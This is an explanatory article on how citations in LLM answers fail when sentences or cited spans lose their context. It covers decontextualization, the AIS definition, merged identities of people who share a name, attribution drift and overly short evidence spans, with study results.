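# Decontextualization failures in LLM answers that cite sources

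## What it means for a source to support a sentence

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and cite a passage meant to support each sentence. A decontextualization failure occurs when the support is clear to a reader who has the whole answer and the whole source, but not to one who sees the sentence or the cited passage alone. The missing context can be as small as the name a pronoun refers to, given two lines earlier, or a year that appears only in a heading. This can happen even when the model has invented nothing and the link leads to the right page.

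Text that a model writes with such pointers is usually called attributed output. The amount of source text a pointer covers varies widely. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on systems that produce attributed output and found that 43% worked with citations to whole documents, 40% to paragraphs, 12% to single sentences and 2% to individual tokens (words or parts of words), though work at the sentence and token levels was growing faster. Some commercial products already cite individual sentences. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of the Claude models, the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and the model can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones. The exact stretch of source text that a system offers as evidence is called the cited span.

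### Checking one sentence at a time

Citing short spans reduces how much a reader must read to check a fact. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin et al., 2025) estimated this amount using summaries for which people had marked the supporting source text. It averaged 128 characters with exact spans and about 4,680 with whole documents. Readers also tend to doubt one detail rather than a whole answer, so *LAQuer* proposes a system in which the reader highlights the doubtful words and gets back only the source text that bears on them.

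Programs and paid annotators check sentence by sentence because sentence boundaries are easy to find and the verdicts can be combined into a score. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had annotators judge whether each sentence written by four search engines was fully supported by its citations. On average, 51.5% of sentences were. Liu and colleagues conceded that one sentence may contain several claims. Other methods therefore split sentences into atomic facts, which are short claims with one piece of information each. Hirsch and colleagues got an average of 2.6 atomic facts per sentence.

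*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the sentence check. Its software splits the answer into sentences and joins the 100-word passages that each sentence cites. An entailment model, trained to decide whether one text, if true, makes another true, then returns 1 if the passages entail the sentence and 0 if they do not.

The two procedures look alike, but only one provides the context of the sentence being judged. Liu and colleagues' annotators saw the question and the full response. The checker, an entailment model that decides whether a text supports a claim, gets only the passages and the one sentence. This difference matters a great deal when the sentence opens with "He", because a human annotator can tell from the context who he is, but the checker's input doesn't specify whom the pronoun refers to.

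### "He was 25 years old"

The standard illustration comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and the system replies that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers, "he was 25 years old".

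Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" on its own, because it is true of some men and not others. Adding the name is not enough, since "George Harrison was 25 years old" was true for only one year of his life. In context, the system's answer meant that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album "Wonderwall Music" was released, which a reader can look up. The album title is in the system's first reply, but Harrison's name is only in the user's first question, so anyone who kept only the system's answers could not recover the full statement.

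Rashkin and colleagues define a standalone proposition as a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once a time is fixed. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies because the reader only needs to know when it was said.

### Decontextualization and explicature

Turning the short sentence into the long one is decontextualization. The definition in general use is that of Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*. Take a sentence *s* and its context *c*, meaning the sentences that come before it. A rewritten sentence *s′* is a valid decontextualization of *s* if it meets two conditions:

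1. A reader can interpret *s′* with no text before it.
2. Read that way, *s′* has the same truth-conditional meaning as *s* has in *c*. In other words, the two are true in exactly the same circumstances.

"Decontextualization: Making Sentences Stand-Alone" gives the example of a line that begins "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final", from a Wikipedia article on Croatia at the football World Cup. The rewrite replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". If a rewriter guessed the wrong team, the new sentence could still be understood on its own, but its meaning would have changed. That is arguably worse than no rewrite, because the new sentence looks complete.

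The definition excludes implied meaning by design. Suppose Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, and Jon replies with the sentence about the 2018 final. Susan will gather that the answer is no, but the rewritten sentence doesn't have to convey this, because Jon only implied it.

It also leaves out the time, place and culture in which someone writes or reads the sentence. Choi and colleagues assume that these stay the same when the sentence moves, which is why the rewrite keeps "thus far". This does no harm when an encyclopedia sentence is rewritten immediately. The assumption is less safe for an answer with citations, where the source may be years older than the answer and a copied "thus far" would seem to mean up to the date of the answer.

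In linguistics, a sentence's explicature is the full statement it makes in its context. The term belongs to relevance theory, an account of how listeners work out what speakers mean. In an example from *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004), Peter asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her, and Mary says no, he forgot to go to the bank. Peter takes "he" to be John and "bank" to be a financial institution rather than a riverbank. The explicature is that John forgot to go to the bank in that sense. Peter also concludes that John was therefore unable to repay Mary. This is an implicature, because Peter reaches it by adding his own assumption about what happens to people who forget to go to the bank.

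The explicature, meaning what a sentence explicitly says once its context is filled in, seems the right thing to test when checking citations. A source could show that John never went to the bank without showing why Mary has not had her money. The drawback is that an answer can still mislead through what its sentences suggest together, even if every sentence is supported.

The explicature has no clear boundary, either. Wilson and Sperber include in it that John was to visit the bank to get money, and to do so legally rather than by robbing it. A rewrite that spelled all this out would be absurd. Choi and colleagues told their annotators to make only minor changes, mostly by copying in a few phrases from the document or deleting some. Their two conditions do not determine exactly how much to spell out, so that remains a matter of judgement.

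### The AIS definition

Rashkin and colleagues built explicature into a definition of support, which they named Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. It applies to a sentence *s* in a context *c*, where *c* now consists of the preceding conversation and a time *t*. They write *E(c, s)* for the explicature. The sentence is AIS if and only if four conditions hold:

1. Along with *s*, the system provides a set of parts *P* of some underlying body of text. That body might be Wikipedia and *P* a single paragraph. A sentence without a citation fails here, however true it is.
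2. A reader can interpret *s* in *c*. If the system had answered the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", it would fail, because it is unclear which band that is.
3. The explicature is a standalone proposition. "Have you heard that album?" is perfectly clear in context, but it is a question, so the definition does not cover it.
4. The explicature, read at time *t*, is attributable to *P*.

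The fourth condition uses the "according to" test. The explicature, *E(c, s)*, is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm the statement "According to *P*, *E(c, s)*" with a chosen level of confidence.

In the Harrison case, *P* is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and says that his debut solo album came out in November 1968. It does not give his age when the album came out, so the hearer has to work it out from the two dates, which Rashkin and colleagues allow. They acknowledge that there is no sharp line between such cases and harder ones. To confirm from the running times of three films that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes, the hearer must add them up and also know that these three films are the trilogy. Real annotators differ in what they know, so the generic hearer is an idealization.

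Rashkin and colleagues designed the test to leave the quality of the source to other measures. If Wikipedia had Harrison's birth year wrong, a wrong age that matched it would still be attributable to Wikipedia.

Conditions 2 and 3 restore the context of the *sentence* before anyone compares it with the source, but no condition restores the context of *P*. Suppose the system cites only the second sentence of the Wikipedia paragraph, "His debut solo album was 'Wonderwall Music', released in November 1968". The hearer must then compare a complete claim about George Harrison with a source that doesn't identify whom "his" refers to. In the study that accompanied the definition, annotators could flag sources that were too short or had unresolved references, and the AIS scores excluded flagged items. That is reasonable for measuring how faithfully a model writes, but it means the scores do not count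 cases of this kind as failures.

### When the document supports the claim and the span does not

Let *A* be an answer, read together with the question that prompted it, and let *o* be the fragment of *A* that someone wants to check. Let *m* be the standalone claim, the full statement that *o* makes in *A*. Let *P* be the cited span and *D* the document that contains it. *D* supports *m*, written *D* ⊨ *m*, if a hearer would affirm "according to *D*, *m*". If the hearer would not, *D* ⊭ *m*.

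Hirsch and colleagues use much the same scheme and require the cited spans, joined together, to support *m*, not just *o*. In one of their examples, the answer contains "They deserve to know what they are eating", where "They" refers to the consumers mentioned in an earlier sentence. The cited text has to mention the consumers, not just contain another "they".

The central failure is then:

*D* ⊨ *m*, but *P* ⊭ *m*.

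The whole Wikipedia paragraph supports the claim about Harrison's age, but its second sentence alone does not, because it includes neither his name nor his date of birth.

In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) tried Anthropic's citation feature by giving the model his own review of the previous year in AI and asking for the top trends. One sentence of the answer began "The GPT-4 barrier was completely broken". The span cited for it opens with Willison's relief that "this has changed completely in the past twelve months". A reader can't tell from the span what "this" was or which twelve months he meant. The span starts at character 288 of the file, after the antecedent of "this". The rest of the span does support the figures in the answer (18 organizations and 70 models ahead of the original GPT-4), so a charitable reader can guess the remainder, but a strict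 checker should not.

Context can also be missing from the answer sentence, when a checker receives *o* instead of the *m* it needs. Given only "he was 25 years old", the checker may reject a well-sourced sentence because "he" is unidentified. It may also accept the sentence based on a passage about a different 25-year-old man, which is false support.

Missing context differs from two more familiar errors. If the system had said Harrison was 31, the claim would be invented (*D* ⊭ *m*), and quoting more of *D* would not help. If it had given the right age but linked to an article on a different musician, some other document would support *m*, and the link would need to be changed. When only context is missing, *D* already contains the evidence, and widening *P* restores support.

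Published error rates often blend these cases. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that write research reports from the web. Among the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported the specific facts only 39% to 77% of the time. Wrong or dead links explain little of that shortfall. Invented facts may explain much of it, but the checker assessed each sentence by itself, so some sentences may have failed because their subject was named elsewhere in the report. In law, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) similarly reports that verifying support remains hard even when the cited authority is already known.

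*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more cleanly between support from a quote and support from the rest of the source. It tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and required them to back every claim with a word-for-word quote. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. When a judge model searched for the missing evidence in the guideline sections Claude had read, the supported share rose to 85.1%. So for roughly 48% of the claims, Claude had read enough text to support the claim but chose a quote that didn't fully support it.

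Not all of that shortfall is lost context in the narrow sense. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of it to details that are in the claim but not in the quote. For example, Claude claimed that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote begins "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" and never mentions the twelfth week, so a fact is missing. The quote has also lost context, because it starts mid-sentence, after the words that identify which patients the recommendation is for.

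## What goes missing when a sentence is taken out of its context

Writers leave out whatever their readers already know from earlier sentences, the heading or the title. Choi and colleagues studied how often this stops a sentence from making sense alone. They showed annotators sentences from English Wikipedia, each inside its full article. The annotators could leave a sentence as it was, edit it so that it made sense alone, or mark it as impossible to fix with small edits.

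In the largest set, which had 11,290 sentences and one annotator per sentence, 31% of sentences stood alone, 60% needed edits to do so and 9% could not be repaired. In two smaller sets, which had 3,890 sentences in total and five annotators per sentence, only about 20% stood alone and 12% could not be repaired. Choi and colleagues suggest that a change in the annotation software may explain the difference. The judgement is also partly subjective. Annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether a sentence could be repaired, but they would often have agreed by chance because most sentences could be. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

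The share of sentences that can't be repaired depends heavily on how Choi and colleagues chose them. They wanted about 90% to be repairable, so they left out plot summaries, which often can't be repaired. They also left out each article's first sentence, which usually names the subject, so the share of sentences that stand alone is probably higher in Wikipedia as a whole.

### The kinds of missing context

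Choi and colleagues then went through 200 of the sentences by hand and counted the edits of each kind:

| What the edit supplies or removes | Share of sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a pronoun or definite phrase | 40.5% | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" |
| Completes a partial name or acronym | 11.5% | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
| Removes a discourse marker | 3.5% | "For instance" goes from the start of a sentence about Alaska |
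| Adds a modifier to a noun | 13% | "In all fights" gains "in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
| Adds a phrase that governs the whole sentence | 7% | A film's Palme d'Or gains "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" |
| Adds optional background | 10% | "Charles Darwin" gains "an English naturalist and biologist" |

The 200 sentences include some that needed no edit and some that could not be fixed. The shares add up to 85.5%, more than the share of sentences that annotators edited, so some sentences must have needed several edits.

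Pronouns are the most common gap and the easiest to notice, since a reader who sees "she" without a name knows that something is missing. Definite phrases are slightly harder to notice. One of the Wikipedia sentences reports that "the competition" took place at the Gibbs Gardens in Georgia in March 2013. The surrounding paragraph mentions casting calls and auditions but never names the competition. The name, *The American Baking Competition*, is in the article's title, so a system that cited the whole paragraph would still not tell the reader which competition it was. Such cases are fairly common. In a pilot, Choi and colleagues' annotators reported that 10% to 20% of the sentences could not be repaired without the full document, and that the title was crucial.

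Discourse markers such as "therefore" and "for instance" tie a sentence to the one before it. Deleting "for instance" changes little, because the sentence makes the same claim without it. Deleting "therefore" or "because" can remove a claim that needed checking. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. If the sentence is split into two atomic facts, it passes the check, because both facts are true and neither includes the "because", which was the only false part.

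A missing modifier is more dangerous than an unresolved pronoun because the sentence looks complete. "In all fights, each round can be no longer than five minutes" reads as a rule for every fight unless the organization is named. Linguists call the missing link bridging, because the reader has to connect "fights" to something mentioned earlier. Phrases that govern a whole sentence can also disappear without the reader noticing. A sentence about a film and the Palme d'Or loses little without the phrase that gives the festival and year, since the Palme d'Or is a Cannes prize and only the year is missing. The loss is much larger in a sentence from the article on the constellation Gemini, in which Pollux begs his father Zeus to make the dead Castor immortal, because the myth then reads as a report of a real event. Some annotators thought this sentence could not be fixed, and others added "In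 Greek mythology".

The table may undercount these less obvious losses. Choi and colleagues found that their annotators sometimes overlooked missing modifiers and dates, and that the model they trained to do the rewriting made similar mistakes. The counts also leave out expressions such as "thus far", which the annotators were right to keep.

### Why news, fiction and technical text are harder

Wikipedia is an easy case for decontextualization because its articles are written for a general audience and require little prior knowledge. Choi and colleagues piloted other kinds of text before choosing Wikipedia and found news and literary writing substantially harder, because understanding a sentence required context with a more complicated structure. They give no figures for the pilot.

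A news story might introduce a minister in the second paragraph, quote a rival in the fifth, and report in the ninth that "the move" had angered "both sides". To make that last sentence stand alone, an editor would have to explain what the move was, who the sides were, and perhaps what they had been arguing about. In a novel, the missing context can include everything that has happened so far and whether the narrator is telling the truth. Social media posts depend on who is talking to whom, and often on a joke or quarrel that isn't on the page.

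Choi and colleagues found that sentences from Wikipedia's medical and mathematical articles were harder to make understandable on their own than those from articles on well-known people and events, because the reader needs background knowledge or information from earlier paragraphs. One of their examples of a sentence that can't be fixed, from an article on thermodynamic temperature, states that the metals' ratios are "even greater" and usually fall between 400 and 1,200. The ratio compares the heat needed to melt a substance with the heat needed to warm the same mass of it by one degree, and the missing comparison is with water, whose ratio is about 80. Copying in a single phrase wouldn't be enough, because the rewriter would have to add most of the previous sentence.

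The figure of roughly 10% beyond repair is therefore probably too low for court rulings, medical guidelines and financial news, which are also the texts for which people most want reliable citations.

### One name, several people

Completing a partial name doesn't identify a person if two people share the full name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two problems with names. The first is that a name can be ambiguous. The paper's example is "Obama", which may mean Barack or Michelle Obama depending on the context. The second is that one thing can have several names, as with "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby", which are the same team. A checker may accept evidence about the wrong person if it misses the first problem, or reject evidence about the right team if it misses the second.

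Chiang and Lee studied what happens when people share a full name. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. Each name referred to an average of 4.6 people or other subjects with their own articles. For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages, and a language model used them to write a biography with citations. The passages came with their article titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the model usually had the information it needed to tell the people apart.

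Llama-2-13b-chat, an openly available model from Meta, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. It combined the birth year of Dick Hanley the swimmer with the death year of a different Dick Hanley, from American football, so the biography as a whole is true of neither man.

The usual way of scoring such a text cannot detect the problem. FActScore, a widely used measure, splits a text into atomic facts and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Hanley's biography scores 100%. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, works in three steps:

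1. Sort the atomic facts into groups, so that each group contains the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about one person.
2. For each group, find the one Wikipedia article that fits it best.
3. Count a fact as supported only if the article chosen for its group supports it.

Any gap between FActScore and D-FActScore comes from facts that are true of a different person with the same name, because the two scores are otherwise calculated the same way. One biography of "John Hemming" credited a historian and explorer with the schooling and the physics degree of two other men of the same name. It scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

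Three paid annotators scored 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama does better than Tulu, another open model, on the first score but worse on the second. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which kept each fact accurate, while Tulu copied less but was better at telling people apart. Staying close to the source's wording therefore does not prevent this error. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model did only slightly better than the small one.

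Chiang and Lee argue that citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their own citations, can miss the same problem because it is also calculated by checking each sentence separately. The argument is sound, but their experiment did not produce an example. The models' citation recall was only 55% to 73%, so no biography was both well cited and mixed up in this way.

Questions about shared names produce similar mixtures. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built 36,098 questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each containing a name that could refer to at least two people or things. They gave models up to five documents that together contained the different answers. A response counted as complete if it gave every answer with the full name it belonged to, and as merged if it combined several answers without saying which name each belonged to.

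One question asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. GPT-4 listed both men with their dates. The smallest Llama 2 model combined their terms as if they were one man, answering that Senator Grundy served from December 1929 to December 1930, "and again" from October 1829 to July 1838. Both sets of dates are in the documents, so a checker that looked for each one separately would find both and miss the error.

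Without worked examples in the prompt, the five models merged answers in 19% to 23% of cases, and even GPT-4 gave complete answers only 39% of the time. Adding two worked examples raised GPT-4's complete answers to 59% and cut its merged answers from 21% to 13%. The merged figures are slightly too high, because the software that sorted the answers also counted as merged every mixture that fit no other category. Reading the documents was not the main difficulty, since the models recovered 77% to 86% of the words in the correct answer when Lee and colleagues supplied only one document, compared with 39% to 63% when they had several documents and several answers to report.

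All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so the rates should not be applied to them. But this kind of error still occurs. In 2026 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google over an AI-generated search summary. According to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026), he said it had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. He ended the suit in August. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* connects the error to a Newfoundland man with the same surname. No court has established exactly how the summary went wrong. In a general statement, Google acknowledged that its features sometimes "miss some context". If the shared surname caused the error, pages about the other man could have supported everything in the summary except the person's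 identity.

### When the speaker disappears

None of the edit types in the table is specifically about who is speaking, but the meaning of a sentence in a news report or court filing often depends on the speaker. Suppose a senator tells a hearing that an app is a danger to children. The hearing record supports the claim that the senator said this, but not that the app is dangerous, because it only documents what people said.

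Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found AI tools making this kind of change while doing a journalist's task. They gathered 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. Each tool worked with 10, 100 and then all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One of the researchers checked the resulting 40 answers sentence by sentence.

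Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination, meaning a statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. These rates are rough because there were at most 15 answers per tool and only one annotator, and Hagar and colleagues call the findings directional.

Many of the errors changed who was asserting what, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. Few were invented names or numbers. A senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Worries that a news article had quoted from a source became a tool's own assertions. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. Attribution drift occurred both in tools that retrieve passages and in the one that reads all the documents at once. Hagar and colleagues did not count these cases separately,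 so the study doesn't show how often they happen.

In attribution drift, the model changes the claim, and the full document does not support the new version, although the cited span may appear to (*P* ⊨ *m* but *D* ⊭ *m*, in the notation used earlier). This differs from the central failure described earlier, in which the document supports the claim but the cited span does not. If the span starts inside the quotation marks, after the senator's name, it contains the statement that the app is dangerous without its attribution. Extending the quotation to include the senator's name would reveal the error.

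### Three ways a check can go wrong

A short invented passage is enough to show what these losses do to a citation check. Suppose an article on the town of Tarnby contains four sentences:

1. Ruth Calder designed the Tarnby footbridge.
2. It opened in 1904 and cost £3,000.
3. Her brother Owen later designed the town's road bridge.
4. It opened in 1911 and cost £11,000.

**The cited span no longer supports the standalone claim.** A model answers, "Ruth Calder designed the footbridge in Tarnby. It cost £3,000", and cites sentence 2 of an article for the price. The article supports the standalone claim that the Tarnby footbridge cost £3,000, but sentence 2 alone does not, because "it" could be a bridge, a school or a ship. A careful checker rejects the citation. Adding sentence 1 to the span fixes the problem without changing the answer.

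**A fragment gains false support.** Another model gets the price wrong and answers, "Ruth Calder designed the footbridge in Tarnby. It cost £11,000." Software splits the answer and sends the checker only "It cost £11,000", along with the article. Sentence 4 of the article contains almost the same words, so the checker accepts the fragment, even though the footbridge did not cost £11,000 according to the article. Replacing "it" with "Calder's bridge" would not help, since Owen is a Calder too. As with Dick Hanley, a name is useful to a checker only if it distinguishes the right person from others in the source.

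**A true fragment is judged unsupported.** The first answer had the right price. If the checker receives "It cost £3,000" from that answer along with the whole article, all the evidence is now available. But the article describes two bridges with two prices, and the fragment doesn't indicate which bridge it is about. A strict checker will judge the fragment unsupported, and an editor or automatic filter that acts on that verdict will remove a correct sentence.

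Making the checker more or less strict cannot fix both of the last two errors. A lenient checker, which accepts a fragment if it is true of anything in the article, will pass both "It cost £3,000" and "It cost £11,000". A strict one will reject both. The fragments have the same form and both prices are in the article, so the checker can't tell the right answer from the wrong one unless "it" is identified as the footbridge.

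## When the cited passage is cut too short

In the first Tarnby case, a careful checker had to reject the citation for a correct price because the cited sentence did not identify the bridge. Systems designed to keep citations short are especially prone to this error. The sentence that states a fact often doesn't identify its subject, so a system that looks for the shortest text containing the fact tends to leave the subject out.

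### Choosing the evidence before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, developed a method in which the model picks short pieces of evidence first and then writes from them. It has three steps:

1. The model reads the source documents and copies out the spans it wants to use, word for word. For a summary it looks for the most important information, and for a question it looks for whatever helps to answer it.
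2. It sorts the spans into ordered groups, one for each sentence it plans to write.
3. It writes one sentence at a time. For each new sentence it receives the next group of spans and all the sentences it has already written.

Each group of spans then serves as the citation for its sentence, so nobody has to search for a source afterwards.

Slobodkin and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini, using it to summarize several news articles and to write long answers to questions. They compared it with the prompting method of Gao and colleagues, which cited whole documents in this test. In the question-answering task, the average citation shrank from 2,153 tokens per sentence to 48. Paid annotators took 35 seconds rather than 59 to check the answers, and 22 rather than 47 to check the summaries.

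When the citations were passages instead of whole documents, the share of sentences that annotators found fully supported rose from 87.6% to 94.4% for answers but fell from 89.3% to 79.9% for summaries. Of 109 sentences that annotators marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the rest of the evidence was often in the same source sentence or an adjacent one.

Some of these near misses are clear cases of lost context. One summary sentence is about Obama's campaign finance report, but its source text begins "The president's campaign finance report". Another names Tarek and his wife Christina, but its source text begins "The couple".

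This happens because the software marks the chosen spans inside their documents. The model can use the text around each span to identify the president as Obama, but the citation contains only the span.

The model's own earlier sentences create a similar problem in the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues compared 113 sentences written with and without access to the preceding ones. About 30% were more cohesive with access, mostly because they referred back better to people and things already mentioned. That makes the text pleasant to read, but it also produces sentences that readers can't fully understand without the ones around them.

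Slobodkin and colleagues argue that the gaps don't seriously hinder fact-checking, since a reader can always look at the full document. That is fair when the document is open with the spans highlighted, but not when a reader gets only the quotation or a checker gets only the span.

### Tracing a single fact to its source

*LAQuer*, by some of the same researchers, then tested these spans more strictly. Hirsch and colleagues built its system in two steps to trace the words a reader highlights to their source.

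First, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrites the highlighted words as a standalone claim, using the rest of the answer as context. In one example, the reader highlights a statement that the key issues included "his views on presidential power", and the model replaces "his" with "Brett Kavanaugh's". The name came from a different sentence of the summary, so the software adds that sentence to the highlight. The search can then also cover the sources cited for it.

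Second, the system looks for spans that support the standalone claim. In the version that worked best, GPT-4o copies them from the source. It is told to choose spans that together fully support the claim, but also to "keep each span as short as possible". These aims conflict whenever the subject's name is some distance from the fact. A second version compared a smaller model's (Llama-3.1-8B) internal representations of the answer and the source. It did much worse, supporting at most 29% of facts in summaries.

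The test data consisted of 65 sets of news articles to summarize and 45 questions from the search engine study by Liu and colleagues. Hirsch and colleagues simulated readers' highlights by using GPT-4o to split each text into atomic facts and software to match each fact to the words that expressed it. They sampled ten facts per text and scored them with AutoAIS, in which an entailment model replaces the human judge of AIS. They scored each fact twice, once as written and once as a standalone claim.

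The texts came from three methods. One wrote without citations, so all the source documents counted as evidence. Another was Gao and colleagues' method, which cites whole documents sentence by sentence. The last was Attribute First. Hirsch and colleagues scored each method's own evidence and then the shorter spans that GPT-4o picked out of it. The table gives the percentage of facts that AutoAIS accepted:

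| Evidence | Summaries, facts as written | Summaries, standalone facts | Answers, facts as written | Answers, standalone facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All source documents | 82.2 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o's spans from all documents | 62.5 | 49.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Documents cited for the sentence | 67.4 | 74.8 | 50.8 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o's spans from cited documents | 55.8 | 44.3 | 56.8 | 52.8 |
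| Attribute First spans | 80.3 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o's spans from Attribute First spans | 71.5 | 42.4 | 83.0 | 69.6 |

### Where the support disappears

When the evidence was all the source documents, making the facts in the summaries standalone moved support from 82.2% to 84.5%, a change within the margin of error. When the evidence was Attribute First's spans, making the facts standalone lowered support from 80.3% to 58.0%. After GPT-4o cut those spans down further, it lowered support from 71.5% to 42.4%.

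A standalone fact contains more information than the original fragment, such as a name, a place or an event, so there is more for the source to support. The cited spans supported the standalone facts less well than the fragments, but the full documents supported both equally well. The added information must therefore usually be in the documents but missing from the spans (*D* ⊨ *m* but *P* ⊭ *m*). If the rewriter had added something false, or something true that the documents never mention, support from the full documents would have fallen too.

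The comparison is weaker because each method wrote its own summaries, so the 84.5% and the 58.0% are for different texts. Hirsch and colleagues did not report how well the full documents support the summaries that Attribute First wrote. A cleaner comparison uses only the summaries written without citations. For those summaries, replacing the full documents with GPT-4o's short spans lowered support by about 20 points for facts as written and 35 points for standalone facts. The 20 points include ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong passage. The additional 15 points are a reasonable estimate of the support lost because the spans lacked context.

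The scores for facts as written may also be too high, because a passage about a different subject can seem to support a fact that contains an unresolved "they". Part of the drop in scores would then come from errors that the standalone version revealed.

Shortening the evidence in two stages made matters worse. Together, the documents for a summary contained an average of 1,682 content words (words other than "the", "of" and the like). Attribute First's spans contained 33, and GPT-4o reduced these to 15. GPT-4o could choose only from text that Attribute First had selected, so it could not recover the subject's name if that selection had left it out. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that Attribute First scored low because it does not add context to its citations, and they recommend making the claim standalone before looking for its evidence.

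A manual review of the results showed that GPT-4o often left out the document's broader theme. For example, one summary stated that the upcoming Supreme Court term would address several contentious issues. GPT-4o found source text for the issues, which included union fees and affirmative action, but did not properly support the part about the Supreme Court.

It is easy to cut a passage too short when citing a news article. A search for the text that best matches a claim about contentious issues before a court will find the paragraphs that list the issues. Those paragraphs may not mention the court if the headline or opening has already introduced it.

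### Question answering and the human check

The question-answering scores look much less worrying. Support from Attribute First's spans fell only from 88.0% to 83.9% when the facts were made standalone. The spans GPT-4o chose from all the documents scored about 65% whether or not the facts were standalone. The only large drop, from 83.0% to 69.6%, was for the shortest spans, which GPT-4o cut from Attribute First's selection. A span selected to answer a question about a subject may be more likely to name that subject.

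However, people judged the same kind of evidence very differently. Hirsch and colleagues checked standalone facts by hand, with 20 examples for each combination of task and method:

| Evidence for standalone facts | Summaries, AutoAIS | Summaries, human check | Answers, AutoAIS | Answers, human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All source documents | 84.5 | 91.5 | 71.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o's spans from all documents | 49.7 | 39.0 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
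| Attribute First spans | 58.0 | 54.3 | 83.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o's spans from Attribute First spans | 42.4 | 31.6 | 69.6 | 50.2 |

AutoAIS and the human check gave opposite results on which evidence better supports Attribute First's answers. By AutoAIS, the short spans supported 83.9% of standalone facts and the full set of documents supported 71.0%. In the human check, the short spans supported only 53.6% and the full set supported 90.9%.

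The human figure is imprecise because it comes from 20 examples. Its standard error of 8.6 points gives a range of roughly 36% to 71%. Even the top of that range is well below 83.9%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The checkers were the researchers who had proposed the task, and they may have been stricter about missing names than other annotators. They checked only standalone facts, so there is no human figure for the drop from facts as written to standalone facts.

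The entailment model probably made errors in both directions. The documents for one answer contained more than 4,600 content words on average, and a model trained mostly on short texts can easily miss evidence in that much text. It may also accept a short span that matches most of a claim but lacks a name the claim includes. If so, AutoAIS underestimates how often short spans lose context, and the small loss in the question-answering results is not reassuring.

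The human figure also differs sharply from the 94.4% that Slobodkin and colleagues' annotators gave Attribute First on question answering. Those annotators judged whole sentences within the answer and saw the spans highlighted in the documents. They could read a name in the line above a span, perhaps without noticing that it was missing from the span. The two studies also used different samples, so this difference in method may not explain the gap.

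### Adding the missing words

The simplest remedy is to extend each span to the full sentence. Slobodkin and colleagues tried this, and AutoAIS rose for every version of Attribute First. The gain was small for the version that annotators had assessed, from 72.8% to 75.0% on summaries and from 89.3% to 91.5% on answers. A smaller model that chose and grouped its spans in one step improved far more, from 48.9% to 83.9% on summaries. Some of that gain may reflect better grammar, because the original spans could be sentence fragments that were hard for the entailment model to process.

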